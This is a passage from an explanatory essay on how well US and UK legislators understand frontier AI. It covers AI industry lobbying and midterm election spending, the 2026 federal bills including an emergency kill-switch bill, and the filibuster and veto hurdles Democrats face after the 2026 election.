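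Critics object that some of these fellowships have links to the technology industry. Kosar nevertheless considers industry-funded and privately funded fellowships broadly positive, especially when they persuade skilled people to stay in government. His view is reasonable, because a fellow who can explain what a helpful-only model is will improve a hearing, whoever pays the stipend, and an office that turns the fellow away may end up relying on a company's lobbyist instead. But a fellow who hopes to work for a developer next year has some reason to avoid offending it. Kosar also asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it could hire the experts directly.

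Such an office would cost little by government standards. The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million. Two groups with opposing views on AI regulation together spent more than that on the 2026 midterm elections.

### Lobbying and election money

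Developers and other technology companies already supply much of what legislators hear about AI. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in Washington in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. The totals for Meta and Google include lobbying on many subjects besides AI. Mass_Driver counted 299 federal lobbyists at four companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI) in 2024.

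In Britain the companies concentrate on ministers. lgonza found records of 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At AISI's parent department, such meetings outnumbered those with everyone else by 8.7 to one. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined. Ministers have good reasons to meet the companies they may regulate, so the number of meetings does not prove improper influence. But ministers who meet mostly with industry will probably learn more about the drawbacks of regulation than about its benefits.

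*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how such contact might lead to regulatory capture, drawing on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the industry's influence over academics, and nine its control of information. The experts were mainly worried about having no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. These are the opinions of a small group of specialists, so they don't show how often companies succeed. But they help explain why more technical knowledge may not protect legislators, who can understand a company's preferred subject in detail and still overlook the subjects it never raises.

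Election spending was a newer source of influence, and AI developers' money went to both sides. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and other technology figures, wanted light federal regulation. Its opponent, Public First, backed by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million.

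Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so the comparison overstates its success. In a New York primary, it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of the state's frontier AI law, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But the victory mobilised advocates of AI safety, and after protests from OpenAI's employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future.

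Campaign spending also failed to secure politicians' agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the industry's funds were changing tactics by late October in response to a backlash from both parties. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general election contests. Money may still matter a good deal after an election, since a lobbyist needs far fewer allies to block a bill than to pass one.

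### Whether legislators lack knowledge or will

Kosar points out that Congress can give its advisory bodies as much money as it likes but does not seem to want to give them more. This suggests that lack of knowledge is not the only reason legislators fail to act. Many of them know they lack expertise but have not paid to get it, partly because voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff.

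Lieu's career shows that knowing about a danger may not be enough for a legislator to pass a law on it. He has a degree in computer science and, according to lgonza, was the only sitting legislator in the world to have signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI began its campaign. In 2023 he argued that legislators lacked the knowledge to write AI rules and wanted an expert agency to do it. Three years later he was still trying to get a frontier AI bill through Congress.

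Lack of knowledge can still keep legislators from acting. A member who does not know that whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers will not try to extend them, and one who trusts a company's board to stop a dangerous model sees no need for a regulator. In these cases, a single conversation could remove an obstacle. In most of the offices Wasil visited, though, staff accepted that the danger might be real but had other work to do. More briefings might have moved AI up their list of priorities, but would not have given a member a reason to spend scarce political capital on it.

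Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and favours strong regulation, believes two events did most to build support in Congress: the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Claude Mythos had already had a similar effect on the White House. If Wiblin is right, advocates should judge their briefings partly by whether a good bill is ready when the next such event occurs.

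A large enough shock might also make the debate less informed. Wiblin expects many more legislators to get involved after such a shock, most of whom will know less than the specialists who work on AI bills now. Public anger could then make interfering with developers attractive for its own sake. Advocates who had briefed only a few allies would have to explain the subject to hundreds of legislators within weeks.

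### The federal bills of 2026

By the summer of 2026 legislators had moved from asking for ideas to writing detailed bills. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released an almost 270-page draft of the Great American AI Act, a framework for governing frontier models. A document of this size seems far from the plain-English rules Kennedy requested in 2023, though its length doesn't show how many members understand it.

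Lieu and colleagues from both parties introduced a narrower bill on emergency powers. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office, regulators could reduce a model's capabilities, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on how serious the threat was. Developers would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve records that investigators would need, including the model's weights. ControlAI was among the bill's supporters.

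Other members of Congress reacted more directly to the attack on Hugging Face. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, was reportedly preparing a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. He had arranged a bipartisan briefing in September on what he considered AI's extraordinary dangers.

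None of these bills had become law by December, but they show that some members of both parties now understand the subject well enough to propose specific duties. Those members disagree about how far to go. A member can support emergency powers to stop a dangerous model and still oppose a general pause.

### The election, the filibuster and the veto

Voters had become more worried about AI by the 3 November election. Two-thirds thought it would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. British opinion is similar, with 87% of people in a YouGov poll for ControlAI wanting developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them.

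Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). Wiblin puts the number of House Democrats at 250 or more. They will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Both will bring knowledge that Congress previously had to get from visitors.

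The result had more to do with other issues than with AI. CBS News attributes the Republicans' difficulties in Alaska to an unpopular war in Iran and high fuel prices, and even Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. A new member may therefore feel more pressure to bring down prices than to regulate frontier models.

A bill also has to get past the Senate filibuster, which lets a minority block most legislation unless 60 senators vote to end debate. President Trump can then veto the bill, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds majority in each chamber. The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

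| Obstacle | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Veto, in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Veto, in the House | 290 | At least 250 | Up to 40 |

A moderate bill seems able to win four Republican senators, since Hawley, Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have all pushed for action on AI. Winning eleven will be much harder, especially while President Trump opposes binding rules. After the election he said of Congress, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us". Democrats are not fully united either. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received help from Leading the Future, stressed that any federal law must protect American innovation.

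Congress has some ways around a veto. Wiblin suggests starting with measures that might attract very large majorities, such as protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reports and better security for model weights. Congress could also attach AI provisions to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. He thinks funding for CAISI would be the most obvious candidate. The funding would help rebuild federal expertise, although the White House could sideline the centre again.

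Congressional investigations do not need the president's signature. From January 2027 Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which legally compel witnesses to testify or hand over documents. Senator Ed Markey has already promised a great many. Wiblin wants committees to ask developers which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety results. A subpoena could force a developer to provide this information, which neither CAISI nor Britain's AISI can do. Companies may contest it in court or answer as narrowly as they can, so the committees will need staff who can write precise questions and recognise evasive answers.
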